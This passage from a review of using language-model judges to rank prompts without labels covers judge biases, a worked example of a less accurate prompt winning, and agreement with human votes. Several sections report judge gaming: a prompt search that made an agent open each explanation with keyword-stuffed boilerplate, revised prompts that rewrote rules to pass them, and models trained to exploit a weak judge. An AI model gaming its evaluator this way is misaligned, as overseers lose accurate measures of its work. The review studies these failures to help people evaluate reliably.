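On six of the nine tasks, the search without labels came within 1.5 points of the search with labels or did slightly better. On the other three, it fell short by 8.5 points (movie recommendations), 10.8 (geometric shapes) and 14.1 (disambiguation). An existing prompt with three worked examples did much better than the search without labels on two of these tasks, scoring 89.6% on movie recommendations and 85.6% on disambiguation.

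These results are weaker evidence than PDO's for choosing prompts without labels. Even in the runs without labels, Singhal and colleagues appear to have picked the final prompt by its accuracy on a separate set of labelled questions. That step could have selected a good prompt that the judge had rejected. One of the two starting prompts also included an instruction for GPT-4o to think step by step, which may explain some of the improvement over the ordinary prompt.

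The clearest example of how the search can fail is disambiguation, where the task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to say that the sentence is ambiguous. Without labels, the judge picked the better of two prompts 42% to 54% of the time, even with ties counted as correct. Showing it more replies didn't help. On average, the rewritten prompts scored about three to five points lower than the originals. With 50 labelled examples, the judge was right 90% of the time, and rewriting improved the prompts.

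### Which tasks suit a judge

PrefPO's results partly support the idea that a model can judge a task well only if it can do the task itself. GPT-5 was almost perfect at logical deduction and formal fallacies, where the search did no worse without labels. It was much weaker at disambiguation, where removing labels lowered accuracy most. But GPT-5 was no better at causal judgment than at disambiguation, and removing labels did not lower accuracy there. This is probably because there was little accuracy to lose, since even the best method that used labels reached only 77.8%.

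PDO's results fit the idea less well. Without any instruction, Llama-3.3-70B answered 49.9% of the questions correctly on Tracking-7 and 43.4% on Geometric, so both tasks were hard for it. Yet as a judge it picked the right answer 89% of the time on Tracking-7 and 59% on Geometric.

The difference probably comes from how easily the judge can check a reply. A reply on Tracking-7 can list every swap, so the judge can go through the list and find the mistake. A reply on Geometric names a shape, and the judge has to work out the drawing from coordinates to check it, which is most of the original problem. In disambiguation, two replies can each give sensible reasons for a different reading of the same sentence.

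PrefPO's other test supports this explanation. It used requests with explicit rules, such as a ban on commas or a minimum of 250 words. The judge had the rules but no labels, and it picked the better prompt 82% of the time. (Some of the winning prompts gamed the rules, a problem that the next section takes up.)

A stronger judge can make up for replies that are hard to check, as Claude 4.5 Sonnet did on Geometric, but it isn't certain to help. In one of Xiang and colleagues' tests on navigation puzzles, with Llama 3 70B as the task model, SPO scored 94.2 when the same Llama model judged and 86.8 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. That gap may be partly noise, because Xiang and colleagues report one combination of models twice, with scores of 82.0 and 89.7.

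The shoe shop's owner can add the returns policy to the judge's instructions to make replies easier to check. This doesn't require labelling any messages.

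## How judge preferences distort a prompt ranking

When two replies are about equally good, a judge's choice often depends on something other than substance, such as which reply came first, is longer or sounds more certain. Researchers call these systematic preferences *biases*.

A judge's bias distorts a prompt ranking only if it favors one prompt over the other. A preference for one position, or for the judge's own writing, usually affects both prompts equally or can be made to. Preferences for length, formatting and confidence usually favor one prompt, because people change those qualities when they rewrite a prompt.

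### Position and authorship

A judge with *position bias* favors the reply in a particular position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this bias in 21 judges by showing them pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts on every run, so repeating its judgments would not have revealed the bias.

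The size of the bias depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on those chatbot answers, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it strongly favored whichever of two summaries came second. Swapping the order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons. It chose the summary in second position both times in 794 of them, and the summary in first position both times in one.

Order also tends to matter more when the choice is hard. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found that changing the order changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on the harder set. Two replies from the same task model are often close in quality, so a prompt owner should expect many reversals.

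The usual remedy is to ask in both orders or to randomize the order. Asking in both orders can reduce the judge's accuracy if every reversal becomes a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, the collection of misleading pairs, and all five judges agreed with the correct verdicts less often, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Every pair there had a right answer, so a tie counted as a mistake. Ties do much less harm in a win rate, where each counts as half a win.

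Judges may also favor their own writing or that of related models, a bias researchers call *self-preference*. One proposed explanation is that judges prefer familiar text, and a model finds text like its own easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared responses that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of responses, self-preference was still clear on coding problems but very slight on health questions, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of it.

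Studies disagree about how common self-preference is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, to exclude the effect of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it.

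Other measurements of family preference are small or mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.80 and 2.63 points, while a Qwen judge penalized its own family by 2.78 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family preference.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may approve its own wrong answer because it doesn't see the mistake. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts a judge as self-preferring only when it favors its own wrong answer more than an equally wrong one from a model of similar ability.

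The dispute matters less for ranking prompts than for ranking models, because the same task model writes both replies. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) relied on this when it used GPT-5.1 to judge pairs of answers that GPT-5.1 had written under different settings. The judge could still favor a prompt that makes the task model write more like the judge. The same bias could appear when a model judges the text of the prompts, if the shoe shop's owner asks a model to improve prompt A and then asks the same model whether A is better than B. The obvious precaution is to use a judge from another company.

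### Length, formatting and confidence

A single sentence in a prompt can greatly change a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) tested a late-2023 version of GPT-4 on a varied set of user requests. The model won 22.9% of its comparisons when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to "Answer with as much detail as possible". Some of that difference may be deserved, because a short answer can leave out something useful, but probably not all of it.

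A statistical adjustment for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment only partly removes the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move another model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

Judges seem to prefer longer answers because those answers appear to contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) separates a judge's preference into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the response contains. Consistent with this, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer in every pair with equal content but marked answers down for obvious filler.

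Soumik measured preferences for length and formatting. In some pairs of answers, one was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. In others, the content was identical, but one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other was plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

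| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

So an owner can't assume that a judge prefers long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred short ones. Content did affect the judges' choices, since all five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. Most of the judges preferred markdown more strongly than people did. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If the shoe shop's chat window shows markdown as stray asterisks, its customers will like markdown even less.

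Length may influence strong recent judges less. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and added empty but authoritative-sounding clauses to some of them. Fifteen judges compared 30 such answers, of which five were entirely correct, and the researchers ranked the answers by wins. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the top five included only half of the correct answers on average. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8, the top five were all correct, but GPT-5.1 judged only three sets of answers and Claude Opus 4.8 only one.

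Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the judge's verdict in any of their 21 judges. One of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, clearly favored expanded answers in Soumik's test. Both results can be right, because Norman and colleagues compared ordinary answers that differed in content as well as length. Soumik's test is closer to the prompt owner's situation, where one prompt may produce much the same content as another at greater length.

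Confidence is harder to separate from quality. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for a bias toward confidence by having a model rewrite wrong answers with phrases such as "It is an indisputable fact that", leaving the factual claim unchanged. *JudgeProfile* (2026) looked at ordinary responses. Of the attributes it lists, assertiveness matched judges' preferences most often, at 64.9%, compared with 61.2% for formatting and 58.7% for verbosity. But qualification, which seems to be the opposite of assertiveness, matched them 64.6% of the time. Judges may favor both because good answers have more of each.

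The risk for the shop is a prompt that tells the assistant never to sound unsure, since judges can easily miss a deleted hedge.

Owners can reduce these distortions by comparing replies of similar length, removing the formatting before the judge sees them, and giving the judge the returns policy so that it can more easily catch confident mistakes. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict also helps somewhat. In Soumik's test, this reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49.

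Correcting for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models, which are trained to score responses, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one after training on data meant to remove the preference for long answers. Length can also be a sign of real quality. When Xu and colleagues removed its effect from rankings of summaries, they found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%, because people had rated longer summaries higher. Deciding how much to correct takes a labelled sample, which a later section covers.

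### How the less accurate prompt wins

Suppose prompt A asks for thorough replies and prompt B for short ones. Both replies are right on 60% of customers' messages, and both are wrong on 20%. Only A's reply is right on 8%, and only B's on 12%. B is therefore more accurate, at 72% against 68%.

When exactly one reply is right, the judge picks it 85% of the time. When both are right or both are wrong, the judge picks A's longer reply 60% of the time.

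| Replies | Share of messages | Chance that A wins | Contribution to A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 60% | 36.0% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 60% | 12.0% |
| Only A right | 8% | 85% | 6.8% |
| Only B right | 12% | 15% | 1.8% |
| All messages | 100% | | 56.6% |

A wins 56.6% of the comparisons and leads by 46 points on the Elo scale, although B is four points more accurate.

A judge that never missed a wrong reply would hardly change this. If it picked the right reply every time only one was right, A would still win 56.0%. The trouble comes from the other 80% of messages, where correctness gives the judge no reason to choose either reply. If q is the chance that it picks A's reply on those messages, A's win rate is

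0.086 + 0.8q

and A comes out ahead whenever q is above 51.75%. A very slight preference for longer replies is enough to reverse the ranking.

Prompt A asks for thorough replies on every message, so the judge's preference for longer replies consistently favors A. The preference would average out if each prompt produced the longer reply half the time. Swapping the order of the replies doesn't help, because A's reply is longer in both orders, and adding more messages would only measure A's false lead more precisely.

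Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the probability that the judge picks A is

σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θ is a reply's quality, x is 1 if the reply is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, c is the strength of the judge's preference for elaborate replies, and κ is the strength of its preference for the reply shown first. Adding any number δ to the quality of every elaborate reply and subtracting δ from c leaves every probability unchanged. The verdicts therefore cannot show whether A wins because it is better or because the judge prefers elaborate replies. In the researchers' tests, 26 times as many comparisons provided no extra information about c.

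They can estimate κ because the same two replies appear in both orders. Showing the judge a long and a short version of the same content allows a similar estimate for length. The quality terms then cancel, leaving only c and κ.

The shop's owner could have a model expand a few hundred of B's replies without adding facts, then ask the judge to choose between each reply and its expanded copy. If the judge picks the expanded copy 60% of the time, A's 56.6% is much weaker evidence that A is better. If two equally accurate prompts were each the only one right on 10% of messages, the same judge would pick the one with longer replies 58% of the time. The check works only to the extent that the added text resembles the extra text in A's replies.

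The owner could also let the judge call a tie when both replies are right or both are wrong. If the judge did so every time, A's win rate would fall to 48.6%, and B would rank first.

### Searching for prompts that please the judge

The more prompts someone tries, the more the winner's score is likely to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose the prompts' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the judge's preferences add an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and error accounts for 64% of their variance.

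If both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer of 20 prompts will appear 9.3 points better than the average prompt but will really be 3.4 points better. The top scorer of 200 will appear 13.7 points better but will be 4.9 points better. The larger search finds a better prompt, but the judge's scores overstate its advantage by 8.8 points rather than 5.9.

An automatic search can make the distortion worse because it writes new prompts in response to the judge's verdicts. If a certain phrase wins more easily than a correct answer, the search may find that phrase.

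Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic search for prompts that help an agent review documents for compliance. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and weighted certain keywords heavily. The search program changed the prompt so that the agent began every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. Wahi's test sets were small and the figures come from single runs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

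Trying the new prompt on fresh documents would probably not have exposed the trick, because the same words would have pleased the same judge.

Telling a judge to be stricter may not solve the problem. In another of Wahi's projects, a judge scored code quality, and 46.3% of its scores exactly matched the reference scores, most of which came from another model that Wahi's team had tuned to match senior engineers. After four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, 42.6% matched. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with the scoring rules unchanged, raised the figure to 51.9%.

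Singhal and colleagues looked for gaming in the prompts that PrefPO produced from requests with explicit rules. They compared these with prompts from TextGrad, which revises prompts by following a model's written criticism. Some revised prompts changed the rules to make them easier to pass. For example, TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65", and other prompts banned words that the original request had allowed.

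GPT-4.1 flagged prompts that seemed to game the rules, by majority vote over three votes. It also rated how readable, well specified and easy to maintain each prompt was. The table includes PrefPO-Minimal, a version instructed to change as little as possible.

| Prompts | Flagged as gaming | GPT-4o's average success | Rating of the prompt's text, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 12.8% | 39.9% | 5.50 |
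| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 88.7% | 5.26 |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 91.5% | 5.16 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 92.7% | 2.76 |

(The success rate for the original requests comes from single attempts, and the others from 20 attempts per prompt.)

The 12.8% are probably false alarms, since nobody had optimized the original requests, but no person checked the flags. The difference between PrefPO and TextGrad is more informative than either figure alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO games the rules less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so bad changes have fewer chances to build up, but they did not test this explanation separately.

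Some flagged changes are also sensible. For example, asking for 65 sentences leaves a margin when the model tends to miscount. But the user then gets a longer text than the request required, and the success rate doesn't reflect the extra length.

GPT-4.1's ratings of the text put the four groups of prompts in the opposite order to their success rates. GPT-4.1 was not asked to predict success, and four groups are too few to establish a pattern. Still, someone who assumed that better-written prompts work better would have ranked these groups backwards.

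A stronger judge limits gaming. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a judge accepted their answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of one model's test answers that were accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while its accuracy went from 61% to 59%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 66% to 78%, and accuracy stayed at 61%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised that model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could improve. However, training changes the model itself, which gives it more ways to exploit a judge than a new prompt would.

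### A search whose gains held up

Optimizing against judges can also produce real improvements. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for an agent that looks through a document collection and writes reports with citations. GPT-5.5 read records of the agent's work and the judges' comments, then revised the prompts. On 500 new tasks, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781 out of 1.

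The scoring made it harder for a report to score well just by appealing to the judge. A report with a wrong answer scored zero, however good its citations looked. For the other reports, judge models answered narrow questions, such as whether a cited page supported a specific claim. GPT-5.5 wrote new prompts using the result for each question, which showed what had gone wrong. With this detailed feedback, its prompts beat the originals by 0.075 on new tasks, but they did slightly worse than the originals (−0.021) when the researchers gave it only an overall score. The researchers ran only two searches of each kind. Scoring everything three times did not increase the gain.

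Lumer and colleagues also measured the gain on 500 new tasks that shared no topics with the tasks used in the search. The gain on the 24 tasks used to choose the winning prompts was 0.202, more than twice the gain on the new tasks. They attribute the gap mainly to choosing the best of several noisy scores. Nearly half the text of the winning prompts consisted of memorized answers, but these didn't help even on the questions they came from. Two more searches with different random starting points produced gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the new tasks.

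A gain that carries over to new topics may still depend on the judge. The original judges were all OpenAI models, so Lumer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 12 of the tasks. The gain was 0.129 with Claude and 0.069 with the original judges. Twelve tasks is a very small sample, but the gain does not appear to depend on using OpenAI's models as judges.

The rule that wrong answers score zero relied on known correct answers. In a search without labels, the judge has to decide which answers are wrong.

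## When judge rankings match human votes and correct answers

A judge can miss many wrong replies and still put prompts in the right order, because a ranking averages over many comparisons and errors that favor different sides partly cancel. *Item-level agreement* is how often the judge's verdict on a single comparison matches ground truth. *System-level agreement* is how closely its overall ranking of systems (chatbots, models or prompts) matches the true one.

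The earlier formula for PDO's duels assumed that the judge is equally accurate whichever prompt gave the better reply. To allow for a lean toward one prompt, let c_A be the judge's accuracy when prompt A's reply is better and c_B its accuracy when prompt B's is. Let m be the average of the two, and let d be half of c_A − c_B. If A's reply is better on a share w of the shop's messages and B's on the rest, A's win rate is

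1/2 + (2m − 1)(w − 1/2) + d

If the judge errs equally often on both sides, d is zero, and the errors shrink the better prompt's lead but don't change the order as long as m is above one half. If the judge favors one prompt, d shifts the win rate, and adding more messages doesn't change the size of that shift.

A judge with an m of 65% and no lean picks the better reply 65% of the time. If prompt A is better than prompt B on 70% of messages, A wins 56% of this judge's comparisons, and only a lean of more than 6 points toward B would reverse the order. If A is better on 55% of messages, it wins 51.5%, and a lean of 1.5 points toward B erases its lead. Without any lean, A's lead exceeds two standard errors after about 270 comparisons in the first case and about 4,400 in the second.

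In most studies of judges, the judge ranks different models, which can differ greatly in performance. But two sensible prompts for one strong model often perform almost equally, as in Peng and colleagues' test with GPT-5.

### Judges that favor the stronger model

Mathematics provided some of the best early evidence that judges can rank models. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had open models answer three sets of maths problems and then judge the answers in pairs. The larger judges, such as Llama 3.1 70B, consistently chose the stronger model's answers more often than the weaker model's. Judges with seven to nine billion parameters did so for over 90% of model pairs.

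The same judges made many mistakes on single problems. When exactly one of the two answers was right, Llama 3.1 70B gave the correct verdict 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the problem set, and Gemma 2 27B did so 42% to 52% of the time. (Judges could also call both answers right or both wrong, so guessing would score 25%.)

These mistakes mostly favored the stronger model, so they did not cancel out. The judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model was right, but often fell below 20% when only the weaker model was. A judge that has to pick one answer might, for example, be right 95% of the time in the first case and 20% of the time in the second. If the stronger model supplies 60% of the right answers, this judge picks it in 89% of these comparisons. If that model supplies only 40%, the judge still picks it in 86%.

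Stephan and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more convincingly. They could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from word choice or patterns of grammar alone. Among models, a convincing style is a fairly good sign of accuracy, so a judge's preference for that style helps the ranking. But when the owner compares prompts, the same task model writes every reply, and a prompt can produce a convincing style simply by asking for it. The judge could then prefer the worse prompt, so these results are weaker evidence about ranking prompts than about ranking models.

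### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. In each comparison, a user had voted for one of two responses. The responses came from nine systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Five judges compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie when a judge's preference reversed with the order.

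Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that judges would often disagree with single votes but still produce rankings close to the voters'. They measured agreement on single battles with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For rankings they used Kendall's tau. With nine systems there are 36 pairs, and if the judge and the voters put D of those pairs in opposite orders, then

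τ = 1 − 2D/36

For 23 pairs of systems, the votes showed a statistically significant winner. The last column below gives the number of these pairs for which the judge also found a significant winner, and how often that winner was the voters' choice.

| Judge | Kappa on single battles | Tau with the voters' ranking | Significant winners that match the voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
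| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

The median kappa was 0.22, so agreement on single battles was low, as predicted. Kappa is a little low here because the sample contained no tied votes, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had predicted. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge reversed 2 of the 36 pairs, 0.67 means 6, and 0.17 means 15.

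The judges' leanings help explain these differences. Luna favored Anthropic's systems by 24.5 percentage points more than the voters did, Opus by 10.1 and Sonnet by 7.2. The voters had ranked the three Anthropic systems last. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh.

Haiku and Flash-Lite favored systems from Google and OpenAI, which took the top four places in the human votes, so the judges' preferences widened gaps that already existed in those votes. This could be a lucky bias, as in mathematics. Or the judges may prefer what voters prefer on average, and do so more consistently than a single voter does.

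With Haiku or Flash-Lite as the judge, 25 verdicts were enough to reproduce the voters' choice dependably for 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes took 50 or more for 8 pairs. Even with the largest samples tested, of up to 100 verdicts, Luna failed to reach the voters' choice dependably for 16 pairs, Opus for 8 and Sonnet for 6.

A judge model's size did not predict its agreement with voters, since Haiku and Flash-Lite are cheap models. Opus may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but the study did not test this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

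### When two judges agree

An owner without ground truth might check a ranking by running a second judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, each from a different company. When two of them agreed on a conclusion, it matched the voters' conclusion 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for a single judge's conclusion.

All of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on a winner for all 23 pairs and were right about 22, the same number as each judge alone, because they made the same mistake. Haiku and Luna agreed on a significant winner for only 8 pairs, and 7 of those were right. An owner would notice that Haiku and Luna seldom agreed, but would not know which judge to drop.

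Judges also tend to disagree with voters on the same battles. When all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This may come from the votes rather than from a bias that the judges share, because each battle has only one person's vote. If that person chose a response that most readers would like less, three good judges would all disagree with the vote. Single votes matter less when results are averaged for each pair of systems, and in those averages the three judges were all wrong about only one pair.

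Han and Kim also report a result from the Arena Team's September 2026 post *Self-preference of AI judges*. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Divided voters may not fully explain why the twelve judges sometimes disagreed with human votes. If the judges always chose the response that most people would prefer, the majority would average 60.6%, and two voters would agree between 52% and 61% of the time. The experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner. The comparison is rough because those experts compared chatbots of very different quality, and the Arena figure may count tied votes as disagreements.

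Judges can match people much more closely when they are compared with the average of several people's ratings. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten people rate how positive or negative each of about 500 sentences was, from 1 to 7. Ten judge models rated the same sentences under various instructions. Their ratings differed from the human average by a mean of 0.37 points, and a judge's overall lean toward higher or lower ratings was typically only 0.07 points. Rating the mood of a sentence is easier than comparing two long answers, so averaging probably explains only part of this close agreement.

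### Choosing one reply out of four

High agreement across a whole dataset can hide weak agreement on the choice that matters. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 user requests from Chatbot Arena, and a program picked the response with the highest score. (Landesberg calls these requests "prompts", but they are not instructions for an assistant.) Three of the four responses came from the same model, one of them with a different system prompt from the other two, so the test includes the kind of difference that a prompt owner creates.

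GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, but its choices captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The correlation came largely from differences between requests. Some requests get good responses from every candidate and others get poor ones. These differences accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Among responses to the same request, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs tied.

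The shoe shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose replies about late parcels are nearly always good and replies about refunds are often bad. A judge that gives every parcel reply a 9 and every refund reply a 4 will agree quite well with the support desk's scores, but it will give prompts A and B the same average.

An owner who ranks prompts does not have to pick the best reply to every message, so the 21% is too low an estimate for that purpose. Even weak agreement within each message can produce a good ranking over many messages, provided the errors don't favor the worse prompt. But the 0.47 is poor evidence that this will happen, because message difficulty affects both prompts and cancels out when the owner compares their averages.

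In Landesberg's test of choices between two responses, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where one had a higher reference score. When it compared the responses directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and reached 78.5% accuracy. Over all the pairs tested, accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Pairwise judging improved results less consistently when the task was to choose among four responses.

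### Three prompts for one model

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for a single task model, as the shop's owner does. GPT-5.4 assessed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts. One gave little guidance, another set out four reasoning steps written by a legal expert, and the third told the model to work out the steps from the court's official guide.

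Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated how thoroughly the responses handled each step compared with the court's own reasoning. Three judge models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) did the same. The models agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 is chance), but each model's ratings correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average.

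All three judges and all three students nevertheless ranked the expert's steps first, the guide second, and the prompt with little guidance last. The gap between the top and bottom prompts was 0.50 points for the students and 0.52 for the judges.

This is encouraging, but three prompts have only six possible orders, so a random ranking would match the students' one time in six. The low correlations may make the judges look worse than they were, because the students gave most responses a 4 or a 5, which left little variation for a judge to match.

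The ranking did not show which prompt best predicted the court's rulings. GPT-5.4 was right in 77% of the 22 cases when given the expert's steps, no better than always predicting a violation. It got one more case right with the prompt that gave little guidance, so following the judges' or the students' preferences would not have improved its predictions.

### Answers that a judge can check

Judges are most accurate when they can compare a response with a known answer. In another test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the same ten models judged whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered 600 very hard questions correctly. The judges had the verified answers, so they only had to decide whether each response matched. Across 60 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning effort, accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%.

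The figure slightly overstates how well the judges did. The researchers treated a verdict as correct when at least 90% of the combinations agreed on it, so a mistake that nearly all of them made would count as a success. People decided the other 47 items.

Those 47 items were much harder for the judges. An average accuracy of 96.5% means 21 mistakes per 600 items. The judges made none of these mistakes on the 429 items with unanimous verdicts, and between about 2 and 12 on the 124 with nearly unanimous verdicts. That leaves 9 to 19 mistakes on the 47 ambiguous items, or an accuracy of roughly 60% to 80%. Replacing one judge model with another changed the verdict on 36.5% of these ambiguous items.

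Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, found that a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 60% to 89% when it judged whether long solutions reached the right result. For stories and other creative writing, which have no correct answer, judges matched people's preferences only about 50% to 64% of the time. A reference text can also mislead a judge when there are many good ways to do the task. GPT-5.2's accuracy at comparing the structure of scientific surveys dropped from 42% to 31% when it was given a reference text.

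Without a reference, the judge has to work out the answer itself, and it tends to fail on the questions that are hardest for the task model. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer 15,336 questions many times and then rank the reasoning behind its answers. On questions where correct answers were rarest, it ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. Its ranking improved steeply as correct answers became more common, reaching half of its eventual gain over chance when about 15% of the answers were correct. On the open questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it reached the halfway point at 37%.

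The pattern remained when every set contained two correct answers and six wrong ones, so the judge was not simply seeing more correct answers on the easier questions. For the shop, a prompt that does better only on the hardest refund disputes may get little credit from a judge, or even lose because of those disputes.

### Small gaps and unfamiliar replies

Even a judge with 96.5% accuracy can reverse a close ranking. If it misgrades 3.5% of each prompt's replies and every mistake favors the same prompt, the measured gap is off by 7 points. That would reverse a 5-point lead in accuracy but not an 8-point one. This is the worst case, and in practice some mistakes usually cancel out.

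Judge rankings can differ from human rankings when the candidates are close and no answer is correct, as with marketing ideas. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 professionals to compare ideas from 16 models. Based on their choices, the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time. Three judges each ranked the models under three sets of instructions, and the correlations between these rankings and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63.

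The judge models in that study are now old, and a human ranking of such similar models is uncertain. The judges tended to put GPT-3.5 Turbo near the bottom, as the professionals did, so a judge may be able to reject a clearly worse prompt even when it cannot rank the good ones.

Good results on one kind of reply may not carry over to another. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated how toxic sentences were, GLM-5.3 came first among the ten models under four combinations of instructions and scale, but ninth under two others. Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek rank answers that another model, Mimo v2.5, wrote with and without reasoning first. DeepSeek placed the correct answer above the wrong one in 85% of pairs in both cases. But when Mimo had reasoned first, DeepSeek's accuracy depended strongly on how common correct answers were, whereas without reasoning it hardly depended on that at all.

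A judge's record is therefore most useful to the shop if it comes from replies by the same task model, with the same settings, to similar customer messages. The test should also compare the competing prompts' replies to the same message, because a judge can do well across different messages just by giving low scores to every reply about refunds.

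## Checking and correcting a judge with labelled data

An owner who has trusted answers to some customer messages can use them to compare prompts without a judge, or to correct a judge. Suppose the shoe shop's support desk writes down the right answer to 200 past messages. The owner can grade both prompts' replies against each answer, and can reuse it for later prompts as long as nobody has used that message to improve them.

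### A fair test of two prompts

The owner first chooses the metric, which here is whether a reply states the policy correctly. A convenient substitute can mislead. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *GFLOWPO* that the probability a task model gives to the right answers on training examples was only weakly correlated with test accuracy for most of their tasks, so their prompt search counts correct answers instead.

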